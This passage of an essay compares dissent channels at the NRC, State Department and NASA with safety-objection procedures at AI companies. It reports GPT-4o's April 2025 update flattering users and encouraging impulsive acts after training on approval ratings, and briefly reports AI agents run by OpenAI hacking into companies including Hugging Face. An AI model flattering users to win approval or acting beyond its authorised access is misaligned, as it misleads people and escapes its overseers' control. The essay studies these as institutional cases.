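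### Separate lists and links to the originals

The most direct way to keep points that a popularity threshold would drop is to list them separately. CAT produces a list of "golden insights", the Department for Transport's term for points that only a few people make but that matter for policy. In live trials, reviewers read a random sample of replies and corrected both CAT's main themes and its list of rare ones. The corrected lists contained 749 rare themes, 90% of which CAT had found.

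That 90% is probably too high. The reviewers could add a missing theme only if they came across it, and the same sampling formula gives their chance of doing so. A warning that appears in one of every thousand replies has about an 18% chance of turning up in a sample of 200. CAT found only 75% of the main themes that people had listed when working independently of it, and the department reports no such test for rare themes. A better test would be to plant known warnings among real replies and count how many reach the final list.

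Reviewers may also delete themes they consider unimportant for policy. They know the subject, but they may work for the team whose plan a theme criticises. Publishing the deleted themes would let others check those choices.

Some researchers would print a selection of original comments instead of a summary. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares rules for choosing them fairly. One standard rule, justified representation, guarantees a place to any like-minded group that is large enough. If the university prints seven comments, a group needs a seventh of the respondents, about 14%, to qualify. The twenty people with the vocabulary warning would qualify only if the university printed a hundred comments. These rules allot space by group size, so they suit preferences better than warnings.

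Asking a model to think of the missing objections is not a good substitute either. When Spangher and colleagues had models write comments on proposed regulations, only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched one that a person had made. About three quarters of labour unions' points concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. The newest models they tested were GPT-5 and its smaller version, and later ones may do better.

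When a summary or an official reply links back to the original comments, readers can check what the analyst left out. Software can now reconstruct many of these links. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on internet regulation and, unusually, cited some of them by number in its reply. An earlier researcher had used those citations to match comments to replies, and the method in *DOCKET* recovered 88% of the matches. It also proposed many more links for comments that the commission had answered without citing them. The university could avoid needing such software by numbering its 2,000 replies and printing the relevant numbers beside each theme.

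## Dissent channels in government agencies

Government employees who think their agency has made a mistake usually have to tell a manager, who may have made the decision in question. A dissent channel is a formal route past that manager to someone who must reply to the employee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has one, as do the State Department and NASA.

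### The NRC's two procedures

An NRC employee can file a non-concurrence against a document that is still under review. Once the agency has taken a position in a signed document, the employee can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). Under similar rules, the nurse in the chatbot case could file a non-concurrence before the committee's decision and a DPO after it.

Under the NRC's (2023) rules, contractors and almost all employees can file a differing professional opinion. Filers should normally try to settle the matter informally first. They must identify the position they dispute, explain their own view, propose alternatives and describe what could happen if the agency ignores them. A manager can file on behalf of someone who wants to stay unnamed, but the programme does not accept anonymous filings.

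A panel of about three experts, including one from the filer's list of proposed members if the filer submitted a list, then reviews the filing. The panel chair cannot be the filer's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss. Before starting its review, the panel writes a summary of the issues and asks the filer to agree to it, which makes it harder for the panel to substitute an easier question for the one the filer asked.

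The panel only advises, however. The head of the office that issued the disputed document normally makes the decision and must explain it in writing. Employees can appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official, but contractors cannot. The 2023 rules set targets of 135 business days for a decision and another 77 for an appeal ruling, about ten months in all.

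While a differing professional opinion (DPO) is under review at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), only people who need the records can see them. After the case closes, the filer can ask for the records to be published, with or without the filer's name, and managers decide whether to publish them. The NRC keeps the file for 30 years. If a published DPO concerns a document on which the NRC sought public comment, the official notice about that document must refer to the DPO, so that readers of the decision can also find the objection.

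After the agency rejects a filer's view, the filer can raise it again only with "significant new information". This stops people from refiling the same complaint, but the filer has to notice the new information.

### Michael Peck and Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the Californian coast. In 2011 the company reported that three nearby faults could shake the plant harder than the earthquake its licence required it to withstand. Michael Peck, then the NRC's chief resident inspector there, objected through both procedures, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon*. New Times, a local newspaper, reported that he filed the DPO on 19 July 2013.

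The two sides disagreed over which earthquake analysis applied. The plant's licence was based on an analysis of an earthquake with a peak ground acceleration of 0.4 g, or 40% of the acceleration of gravity. PG&E had also analysed a 0.75 g earthquake on the offshore Hosgri fault, and the NRC reasoned that this second analysis covered the newly assessed faults.

In *Letter from Dr. Michael Peck to Senator Barbara Boxer*, Peck (2015) called comparing the accelerations "meaningless" because PG&E had used more lenient methods and assumptions for the Hosgri analysis. In PG&E's own figures, the 0.4 g earthquake put about twice as much stress on the control rod mechanisms as the 0.75 g one did. Peck argued that the new shaking would far exceed the equipment's limits under the stricter analysis. He thought PG&E needed a licence amendment, which would have given the public notice and a chance to request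 a hearing.

The panel and the office director ruled against Peck, who appealed. On 25 August 2014, before the appeal was decided, the Associated Press revealed the filing. The next day, according to emails the NRC later released, the programme's manager asked staff to start checking the file for publication, which they normally did only after a case closed. The executive director rejected the appeal on 9 September, and the file was public the next morning. Within an hour PG&E announced a study that found the plant safe, according to New Times' *Solid Ground*.

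Friends of the Earth's *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014) accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of suppressing an inspector's report on earthquake safety for more than a year. The NRC was following its rule that open cases stay internal, but the rule kept the inspector's filing from people living near the plant for about 13 months, until the Associated Press reported it.

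Peck did not get the plant shut or its licence amended. In the letter he complained that the NRC had been "more focused on justifying past decisions" than on the issues he had raised. This is the view of someone who lost, but it fits a procedure in which the office that made a decision also rules on the first challenge to it. Peck's main claim was about whether the plant complied with its licence, so the absence of an accident does not settle the dispute. The file contains eight documents, including the filing, the panel's report, the appeal and both decisions, so an engineer or lawyer can still check that claim.

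### Faster answers since March 2026

The NRC has since drastically shortened its procedure for differing professional opinions (DPOs). The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to keep a DPO's effect on schedules in proportion to the safety significance of the issue, and an executive order of May 2025 called for faster licensing. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), which came out of a June workshop with former commissioners, managers and staff, also recommended resolving DPOs faster and scaling the process to safety significance.

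*NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes a faster process for reviewing staff objections at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The agency aims to finish a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days and a non-concurrence in 11 to 15, down from 59. Staff rank each issue by safety significance, check whether the agency has already dealt with it, and work on nothing else until they finish. Two trials with non-concurrences averaged 7.5 days. Mike King, the executive director, said that staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer and that many of the issues matter little for safety. He also said that the reviews will be as thorough as before.

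Giving reviewers time to concentrate is a clear improvement, and an answer that arrives after 14 months may be too late to matter. But the 2023 rules gave the panel 75 business days to write its report, and gave the filer up to ten to comment on the summary of issues. The ranking could also work against a case like Peck's. The NRC thought his issue had no immediate safety significance, so a screening tool that reflected that view would probably have given it the least time. The trials covered only non-concurrences, so they are weak evidence of how the faster procedure will handle a dispute over decades of licensing documents.

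The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is rewriting many of its rules. In September 2026 two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, wrote to the NRC's chairman about the changes, which they counted as 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. In the letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about the changes, with the managers' replies, within 15 days.

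In one case, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff paper on cutting back reactor inspections informed the commissioners of a formal staff objection (a non-concurrence) to the test for which inspection findings count as more than minor. The NRC put the objection and its resolution in an enclosure that is not public, so outsiders can learn that somebody disagreed but not why. The Commission approved new criteria for the test on 25 March 2026, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

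### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's dissent channel grew out of a protest. In April 1970, twenty foreign service officers sent the secretary of state a letter condemning the invasion of Cambodia. The White House wanted them fired, but they kept their jobs. In February 1971 the department announced that officers could submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), the magazine of the diplomats' association.

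State Department instructions in November 1971 emphasised that dissent should stay "in-house", at least at first. The chairperson of the Open Forum, a staff body, objected that the rules did not oblige anyone to act on a dissent. In April 1972 the department formally created the channel and put its Policy Planning Staff in charge of responding, according to AFSA's *The State Department Dissent Channel*.

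The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its manual, opens the channel to employees who are US citizens and limits it to substantive questions of foreign policy. Local embassy staff, who often know the country best, cannot use it. The Policy Planning Staff should acknowledge a message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. Senior officials receive the message, and anyone who punishes the writer or reveals the writer's identity to unauthorised people can face discipline. Dissenters have no equivalent of the NRC's independent panel and hardly anyone to appeal to, since the Secretary of State's own policy staff write the reply.

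The telegram most often linked with the State Department's Dissent Channel is older than the channel. In March 1971 the Pakistani army began killing civilians in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger stayed silent, partly because Pakistan's ruler was passing messages between them and China. On 6 April, 20 American officials in Dacca signed a telegram dissenting from this policy, citing the department's new talk of "openness". Archer Blood, the consul general, sent it with a note supporting them.

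The signers of the Blood telegram objected mainly on moral grounds, because Washington had failed to denounce atrocities. In an added note, Blood predicted that the Bengalis would probably win and form an independent country, so backing Pakistan meant backing the likely loser. Bangladesh became independent that December. By then the department had cut short Blood's posting and moved him to a desk job in Washington. The telegram did not change the policy. The official record is now open, so historians can compare his forecast with the reasoning of the people who ignored it.

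On 13 July 2021, 23 people at the American embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that Afghan forces could collapse soon after the American withdrawal, and urged the department to speed up the evacuation. The Taliban took the city on 15 August. When a House committee later demanded the cable, Antony Blinken, the Secretary of State, resisted for months, arguing that disclosure would deter future dissenters. The committee threatened to hold him in contempt, and in May 2023 the department let the committee's leaders read the cable with the names removed.

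Blinken was right that people write more frankly when they expect confidentiality. But removing the names addressed most of that concern, and the department could have offered to do so at the start. Confidentiality also makes the channel hard to assess. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* notes that the messages are difficult even to count, although there seem to be only a few a year. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) credits recent dissents with starting new policies and adapting old ones, but outsiders cannot check this because the messages are still classified.

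Some dissents now work more like petitions. In 2017, a message against President Trump's travel ban gathered more than 1,000 signatures, according to FedScoop's *Gov Actually Episode 7*. The White House press secretary said the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". Collecting that many signatures shows how widespread an objection is, but a message that so many people have seen is unlikely to stay confidential.

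Conditions for diplomats who use the channel have become harsher since January 2025. An executive order in February 2025 made failing to faithfully carry out the president's foreign policy grounds for dismissal. The department also began to consider "fidelity" to policy when promoting diplomats. Neither change forbids anyone to write a dissent and then carry out the policy, as the channel assumes they will. But an officer deciding whether to sign a dissent must now guess whether a promotion board will mistake it for a lack of fidelity.

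### Columbia and NASA's formal dissent

NASA had no comparable procedure in January 2003, when a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers who studied the film could not tell how badly the foam had damaged the wing, and wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The board that investigated the accident counted three requests.

Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, asked colleagues who had a formal requirement for the pictures. They did not identify anyone, and Ham had the inquiry to the military stopped without speaking to the engineers who wanted the pictures. Rodney Rocha, a leader of the team assessing the damage, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later said he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command. Columbia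 broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had reversed the burden of proof, as happened before the Challenger launch. Engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, and managers refused them the pictures that might have shown it. The board also judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible if NASA had learned early enough of the hole in Columbia's wing.

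Rocha's explanation is the best argument for a dissent channel, because a formal right to go over a manager's head makes doing so less of an affront. The case also shows that a channel can be too slow to help. The flight lasted 16 days, and an answer under the NRC's old timetable would have arrived months after it ended.

The procedure that NASA adopted after the Columbia accident is meant to move disagreements quickly up the management chain. A member of a project team can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. When there is time, the two sides write a joint statement of the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and send it to the next level of management. Dissenters can appeal level by level to the NASA administrator, and the decision goes into the project's records. Engineering, safety and medical staff also have their own lines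 of authority, separate from the managers responsible for budget and schedule.

The joint statement is useful because it separates disputed facts from judgments, which the nurse's committee never did. It also prevents either side from describing the other's case unfairly, although people on opposite sides of an urgent argument may struggle to write one.

Before a shuttle launch in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded their objections to flying because more foam might come loose. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, accepting the risk of damage to the shuttle because the crew could shelter on the space station. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, for the same reason. The flight went well, which proves little about a risk that everyone thought fairly small, but anyone reading the record can see what Griffin knew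 and why he went ahead.

### The Starliner flight

In June 2024, several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed flight. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring them home safely. After weeks of argument, NASA decided in August to return it empty, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March. Starliner landed safely, though another thruster failed on the way down. As with the 2006 launch, the safe landing does not prove which side judged the risk correctly.

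The decision was cautious, but the debate leading to it had gone badly. NASA published its investigation in February 2026 and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators found that the wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced technical decisions, and that disagreements over how to bring the crew home had led to unprofessional conduct. Interviewees described shouting in meetings, and some felt that managers dismissed views that did not support the result the managers wanted. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said the failures of decision-making and leadership were more troubling than the hardware failures.

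By then, NASA had had a formal dissent procedure for years. The procedure gives people who have lost an argument somewhere to take it, but it can't make people in a meeting listen, and those whom managers brush aside may decide that a formal dissent would be brushed aside too. Still, the crew did not fly home in a capsule that many engineers distrusted. That was a better result than Columbia's, and it came from people arguing openly over several weeks.

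In July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees, many of them anonymously, signed the *Voyager Declaration*, an open letter against budget cuts and other changes. They warned of a "culture of organizational silence" that departed from the lessons of the Columbia disaster, and asked NASA not to weaken the independent safety authorities.

The table sets out the three procedures as the agencies' rules describe them.

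| | NRC | State Department | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Employees and contractors | Employees who are US citizens | Members of project teams |
| Who answers | Head of the office responsible, then the executive director | Policy Planning Staff | Next level of management, up to the administrator |
| How soon | 11–21 business days since March 2026 (135 before) | Normally 30–60 working days | Quickly, with no fixed number of days |
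| Who can read the file | The public, if the filer asks and managers agree | Senior officials | Managers concerned; kept in project records |
| Return of a rejected view | One appeal, then only with significant new information | No separate appeal | Appeals level by level |

### Retaliation and trust

All three agencies forbid reprisals. The NRC's rules list the most remedies, including a complaint to the inspector general, a union grievance and an appeal to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. They also prohibit managers from marking people down for taking part. The NRC finished a study of reprisals and their chilling effect in 2018 and later used it in revising the rules.

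Good figures on how often filers suffer for filing are hard to find, partly because there are so few of them. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, has broader evidence. In its 2010 survey, about a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and believed others knew they had done so also perceived threats or reprisals. That survey relied on people's own impressions and covered wrongdoing, whereas most dissenters are challenging a judgment. Managers may forgive such a challenge more easily, but the law protects it less. American whistleblower law generally does not cover disagreement with a lawful policy decision unless the employee reasonably believes that it reveals something such as a breach of the law or a serious danger to public safety.

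A few dissenters have held senior posts after filing. Melanie Galloway and two other NRC employees appealed in 2006 over the licensing of nuclear fuel plants. She was an acting deputy division director when the ruling came in 2008, and in 2014 she was among the senior staff copied on emails about Peck's appeal. One career can't show that filing is safe, but a new employee deciding whether to file would probably find hers more persuasive than the rulebook.

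The protections around dissent channels have weakened since 2025. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency put about 140 employees on leave for signing a public letter of dissent, and it later dismissed some of them. Because they did not use an internal channel, the case does not show what happens to people who do. In February 2026 the government completed a rule allowing the president to move career officials who influence policy, an estimated 50,000 people, into a category without the usual right to appeal against dismissal. A ban on reprisals protects employees less if they cannot challenge a dismissal before an independent body.

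### Whether a channel only absorbs dissent

The oldest criticism of dissent channels is that they let an agency collect objections without changing its policy. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) argues that the Nixon administration misled the public by presenting the State Department's channel as a way to give ordinary diplomats more influence. An officer who has used the channel may feel they have done their duty to speak, and the department can point to it when critics accuse the department of ignoring its experts. Keeping the argument internal also hides it from Congress and the press, which might have forced a change.

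The cases give the critics considerable support. Peck, Blood's staff and the Kabul signers did not get the policies they wanted, and Peck's filing drew wide attention only when a news agency found it. But dissents that succeed quietly rarely become famous, as these cases did. Under the NRC's 2023 rules, when a manager and a filer settle a dispute early, the filer withdraws the DPO and the file stays internal. The public record therefore overstates how often dissenters lose.

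A count of upheld objections would also miss partial successes. In the fuel plant case, the executive director supported the panel's conclusions against the three employees but ordered staff to revise some of the agency's licensing guidance.

The usual reply to the critics is that the file matters later. It has mattered when someone outside the agency had a reason to look for it and the power to get it. Accident investigators found Rocha's unsent email, and a congressional committee obtained the Kabul cable. Few ordinary disagreements lead to an inquiry. Of the three agencies, the NRC does the most to make files findable without an inquiry. It numbers each case, keeps the file for decades and can publish it in full. But even the NRC doesn't require anyone to reread a closed file when a new earthquake study comes out.

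## Safety objections inside AI companies

An engineer who thinks an AI model is unsafe to release is in a weaker position than a Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspector with doubts about a reactor. The engineer's employer sells the model and writes most of the rules on who must answer an objection, while the inspector works for an agency that does not sell electricity and whose rules entitle the inspector to a written decision.

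An engineer with a safety objection usually raises it with colleagues first. It may then go to an internal group that advises on releases, and an executive decides. The objection reaches the board and outside regulators later, if at all. In the best-documented case, at OpenAI, it went no further than the release decision.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, a pattern researchers call sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

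The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, checks safety and has experienced staff talk to the model. It then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version. For one update, the automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its release process had no test for it.

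The company chose favourable numbers over the impressions of a few staff and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it saw that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI later said the release was "the wrong call" and acknowledged that the testers had noticed something its measurements missed.

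Those measurements were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings to help train the update, and its A/B tests also counted them. Because the model was trained partly to win approval, its good ratings did not show whether it had won them by flattery. The testers' judgment was more independent. The chatbot committee would make a similar mistake if it answered the nurse with a satisfaction survey, because students whose crisis messages the filter had missed would be unlikely to respond.

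The testers' objection was also hard to act on, because nobody could check a feeling that something was off. OpenAI could withdraw the update within days, so overruling a vague warning was less risky than it would be before a shuttle launch, though many people were by then asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch.

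The new rule directly addresses the mistake, because a tester's impression can now be enough to stop a release. OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or who judges whether their worry is serious enough. It also did not disclose how many had doubts in April 2025 or who overruled them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same objection would succeed today.

### A concern that OpenAI has already rejected

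A tester with similar doubts could now also use OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which the company revised in January (OpenAI, 2026). The policy separates safety concerns from misconduct such as fraud or harassment. OpenAI prefers that staff raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. Staff who are uncomfortable with that, or who think an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or report anonymously through the company's Integrity Line.

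Compliance reviews the concern with subject experts. It can refer the matter to senior leaders, the board's Safety and Security Committee or the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on releases. The group works under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. In the April 2025 version, the group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

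OpenAI asks staff to escalate safety concerns that are "not being addressed through discussion" and collaboration. This clearly covers an engineer whose manager ignores an email, but it is less clear how it applies to one whose colleagues discussed the concern for a week and rejected it.

OpenAI advises someone who disagrees with a decision to consider whether it was well intended, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." Compliance applies a similar test, checking whether the right people are deciding, or have decided, with enough information. If they have, it can end the review without anyone reconsidering whether the decision was right.

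The GPT-4o decision might well have passed this test, because the people responsible knew about the testers' unease and weighed it against the numbers. A tester could have argued that the decision-makers lacked enough information because nobody had measured sycophancy, but only a tester who had identified sycophancy as the problem would have thought to argue this.

An OpenAI engineer who has lost an argument about safety can still file a concern. The company's ban on retaliation covers anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, and staff can escalate at any time. But the engineer has no right to written reasons or to a fresh panel like the NRC's. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises staff at AI companies, lists the missing appeal among the policy's gaps in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI credits OpenAI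 with new deadlines, such as acknowledging a report within two business days, but these appear only in the policy's section on misconduct.

Compliance could look at the substance as well as the procedure. Its staff are probably worse judges of a model than the people who built it, which is a reason to limit them to procedure, but Compliance already consults experts and could ask one who had no part in the decision.

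### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written down

At Anthropic, how an employee raises a safety objection depends on whether they think the company has broken its own rules or misjudged a risk. The rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026).

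Anthropic employees who think the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) can report this anonymously. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, document the report and its findings, and update the board every quarter, even on reports it could not substantiate. AIWI points out that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because unpublished policies cover other misconduct.

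An Anthropic employee who thinks the company followed every rule and still misjudged a risk can criticise its Risk Reports. The company publishes one every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. Staff experts draft the report, and the company asks other employees to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive these criticisms and decide whether to go ahead. They must then send the report, the decision and the criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors.

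An employee's overruled objection reaches people who can question the chief executive, which OpenAI's policy does not guarantee. But it reaches them after the decision. The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

The public gets a redacted version of the report, and Anthropic does not promise to publish the staff's criticisms. However, if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, an independent reviewer must see a nearly complete text and publish a commentary that includes any disagreements and the reasons for them. The public could therefore read an outside reviewer's objection without seeing the same objection from an employee.

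Risk Reports can also lead Anthropic to revise an earlier judgment, even if nobody has objected to it. According to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its February verdict.

Staff criticism matters more now because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) relies more on judgment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from 2023, the company promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic has since replaced fixed lists of safeguards for future models with arguments about risk, although it still promises to delay in some circumstances. Employees may now have to persuade the company that an argument is weak in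 cases where they could once have accused it of breaking a promise.

Google DeepMind has published much less about staff objections. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework requires an internal governance body to accept the case for a model's safety before general release if the model has reached certain dangerous capabilities. In January 2026 AIWI listed the company, with Meta and xAI, among those that had not published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind's staff may have good internal routes for raising objections, but people deciding whether to work there cannot check.

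| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published route for staff | Policy on misconduct and safety concerns | Procedure for breaches of the RSP; criticism of Risk Reports | None as of January 2026 |
| Who decides on risky releases | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance body |
| What reaches the board | Concerns that Compliance chooses to refer | Staff criticism of Risk Reports; quarterly updates on reported breaches | Not published |
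| Second hearing for a rejected concern | No appeal; staff may go to Compliance | No appeal; a new Risk Report every three to six months | Not published |

### How outsiders rate the policies

Some ratings of AI companies' whistleblowing policies measure disclosure and others measure quality. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) rates whether outsiders can read a company's policy. In November 2025, OpenAI had published its policy, while Anthropic had no public policy but had described one in its answers to the institute's survey. The institute's companion indicator, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), rates the content. The survey asks, for example, which channels staff can use and whether former employees have less protection. A company that publishes a weak policy can therefore score better on transparency than one that keeps a strong policy private.

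AIWI mostly assessed the quality of OpenAI's policy. It found that the 2026 revision at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical, and called the policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier AI company. It also said that the Compliance team's independence from executives was unclear. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so AIWI may not have caused the improvements.

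AIWI also cites research showing that internal whistleblowers make up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that internal reporting may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure is weak evidence for that, because most whistleblowers may tell their employer first.

None of these ratings measures what happens to a concern after someone raises it. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, asks companies to publish how often staff use internal channels and how the cases end. OpenAI had not committed to this when the article appeared in late 2025. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether staff rarely use a channel because they are content or because they do not trust it.

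### A warning about one user

The clearest case disclosed in 2026 of OpenAI overruling its staff concerned a user, not a model. In June 2025 OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who had described gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended telling the police, but leaders overruled them because the conversations did not meet the company's threshold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI closed the account, and the user opened another. In February 2026 the user killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

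Accounts differ on who decided not to contact the authorities. Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, attributes the decision to a group of staff who debated the question. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegations that the company's investigations team found a "credible threat" and recommended alerting the police, but that the global affairs team, whose work includes public relations, overruled it. Investigators overruled by another team have lost an objection in a way that staff who changed their own minds have not. A dated record of the recommendation, the reply and who made the decision would settle the matter, and the lawsuits may produce one.

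OpenAI set a high threshold because a low one would send the police to many people who had only been venting or writing fiction. A single case cannot show where the threshold should be, because nobody has published how many similar accounts staff flagged without any violence following. Still, the staff who wanted to call the police were right that the danger was real. OpenAI said in February 2026 that changes it had since made would have sent the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

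### The right to criticise after leaving

An employee who loses an argument can resign and make the objection in public. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements could make this very expensive. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts how Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, announced his resignation in April 2024. He had refused to sign an agreement that would have permanently barred him from criticising the company or even mentioning the agreement. He therefore risked losing shares that reporters valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth.

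Kokotajlo disclosed this on 11 May 2024, and the news site Vox published an investigation six days later. The next day Altman promised that OpenAI would not take back anyone's vested shares. The company then dropped the clause from its standard agreement and released former employees from it, except where the obligation was mutual. Hundreds of people may have signed the agreement. Before these disclosures, outsiders could see that former staff rarely criticised OpenAI, but not that many had agreed to stay silent.

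On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, to create anonymous ways to raise concerns, to support open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name, and he still leads a research team there.

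Several companies have met some of these requests. OpenAI opened its anonymous line in April 2024, before the letter, and published its policy that October. Anthropic removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements, and its RSP now rules out any clause that would stop former staff from raising safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute scored companies on this point out of 10, giving Anthropic 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers 0.

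OpenAI has not accepted the request about confidential information. In its announcement of the 2026 policy, OpenAI (2026) says that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

That limit became the centre of a dispute in autumn 2026. Over the summer, AI agents run by OpenAI had hacked into several companies, most seriously the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on the investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact.

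OpenAI accused three safety researchers it had fired, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni, of mishandling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said that OpenAI gave him a different reason, his communication with METR, and gave it only orally (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Wang said that the company cited her access to an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three say that OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when Wang asked. They also deny leaking to the press.

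OpenAI told NPR that all three fired employees had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with outside evaluators (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company also shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and both sides may be partly right, since a person can mishandle information and still have a sound concern. The three do not describe a particular objection that OpenAI overruled, and the case matters more for the next employee who has one. The Raising Concerns Policy protects reports to government bodies, but METR is not one, so an employee who shares a worry with an outside evaluator has to rely on unwritten norms. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with such organisations.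 The company said it agreed with their recommendations.

The letter's warning that colleagues are now afraid to speak is hard to check. In July, before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees signed a public call to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Staff at Anthropic have also disagreed openly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when the researcher resigned in September, key staff who stayed publicly endorsed the warning.

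### What the law protects

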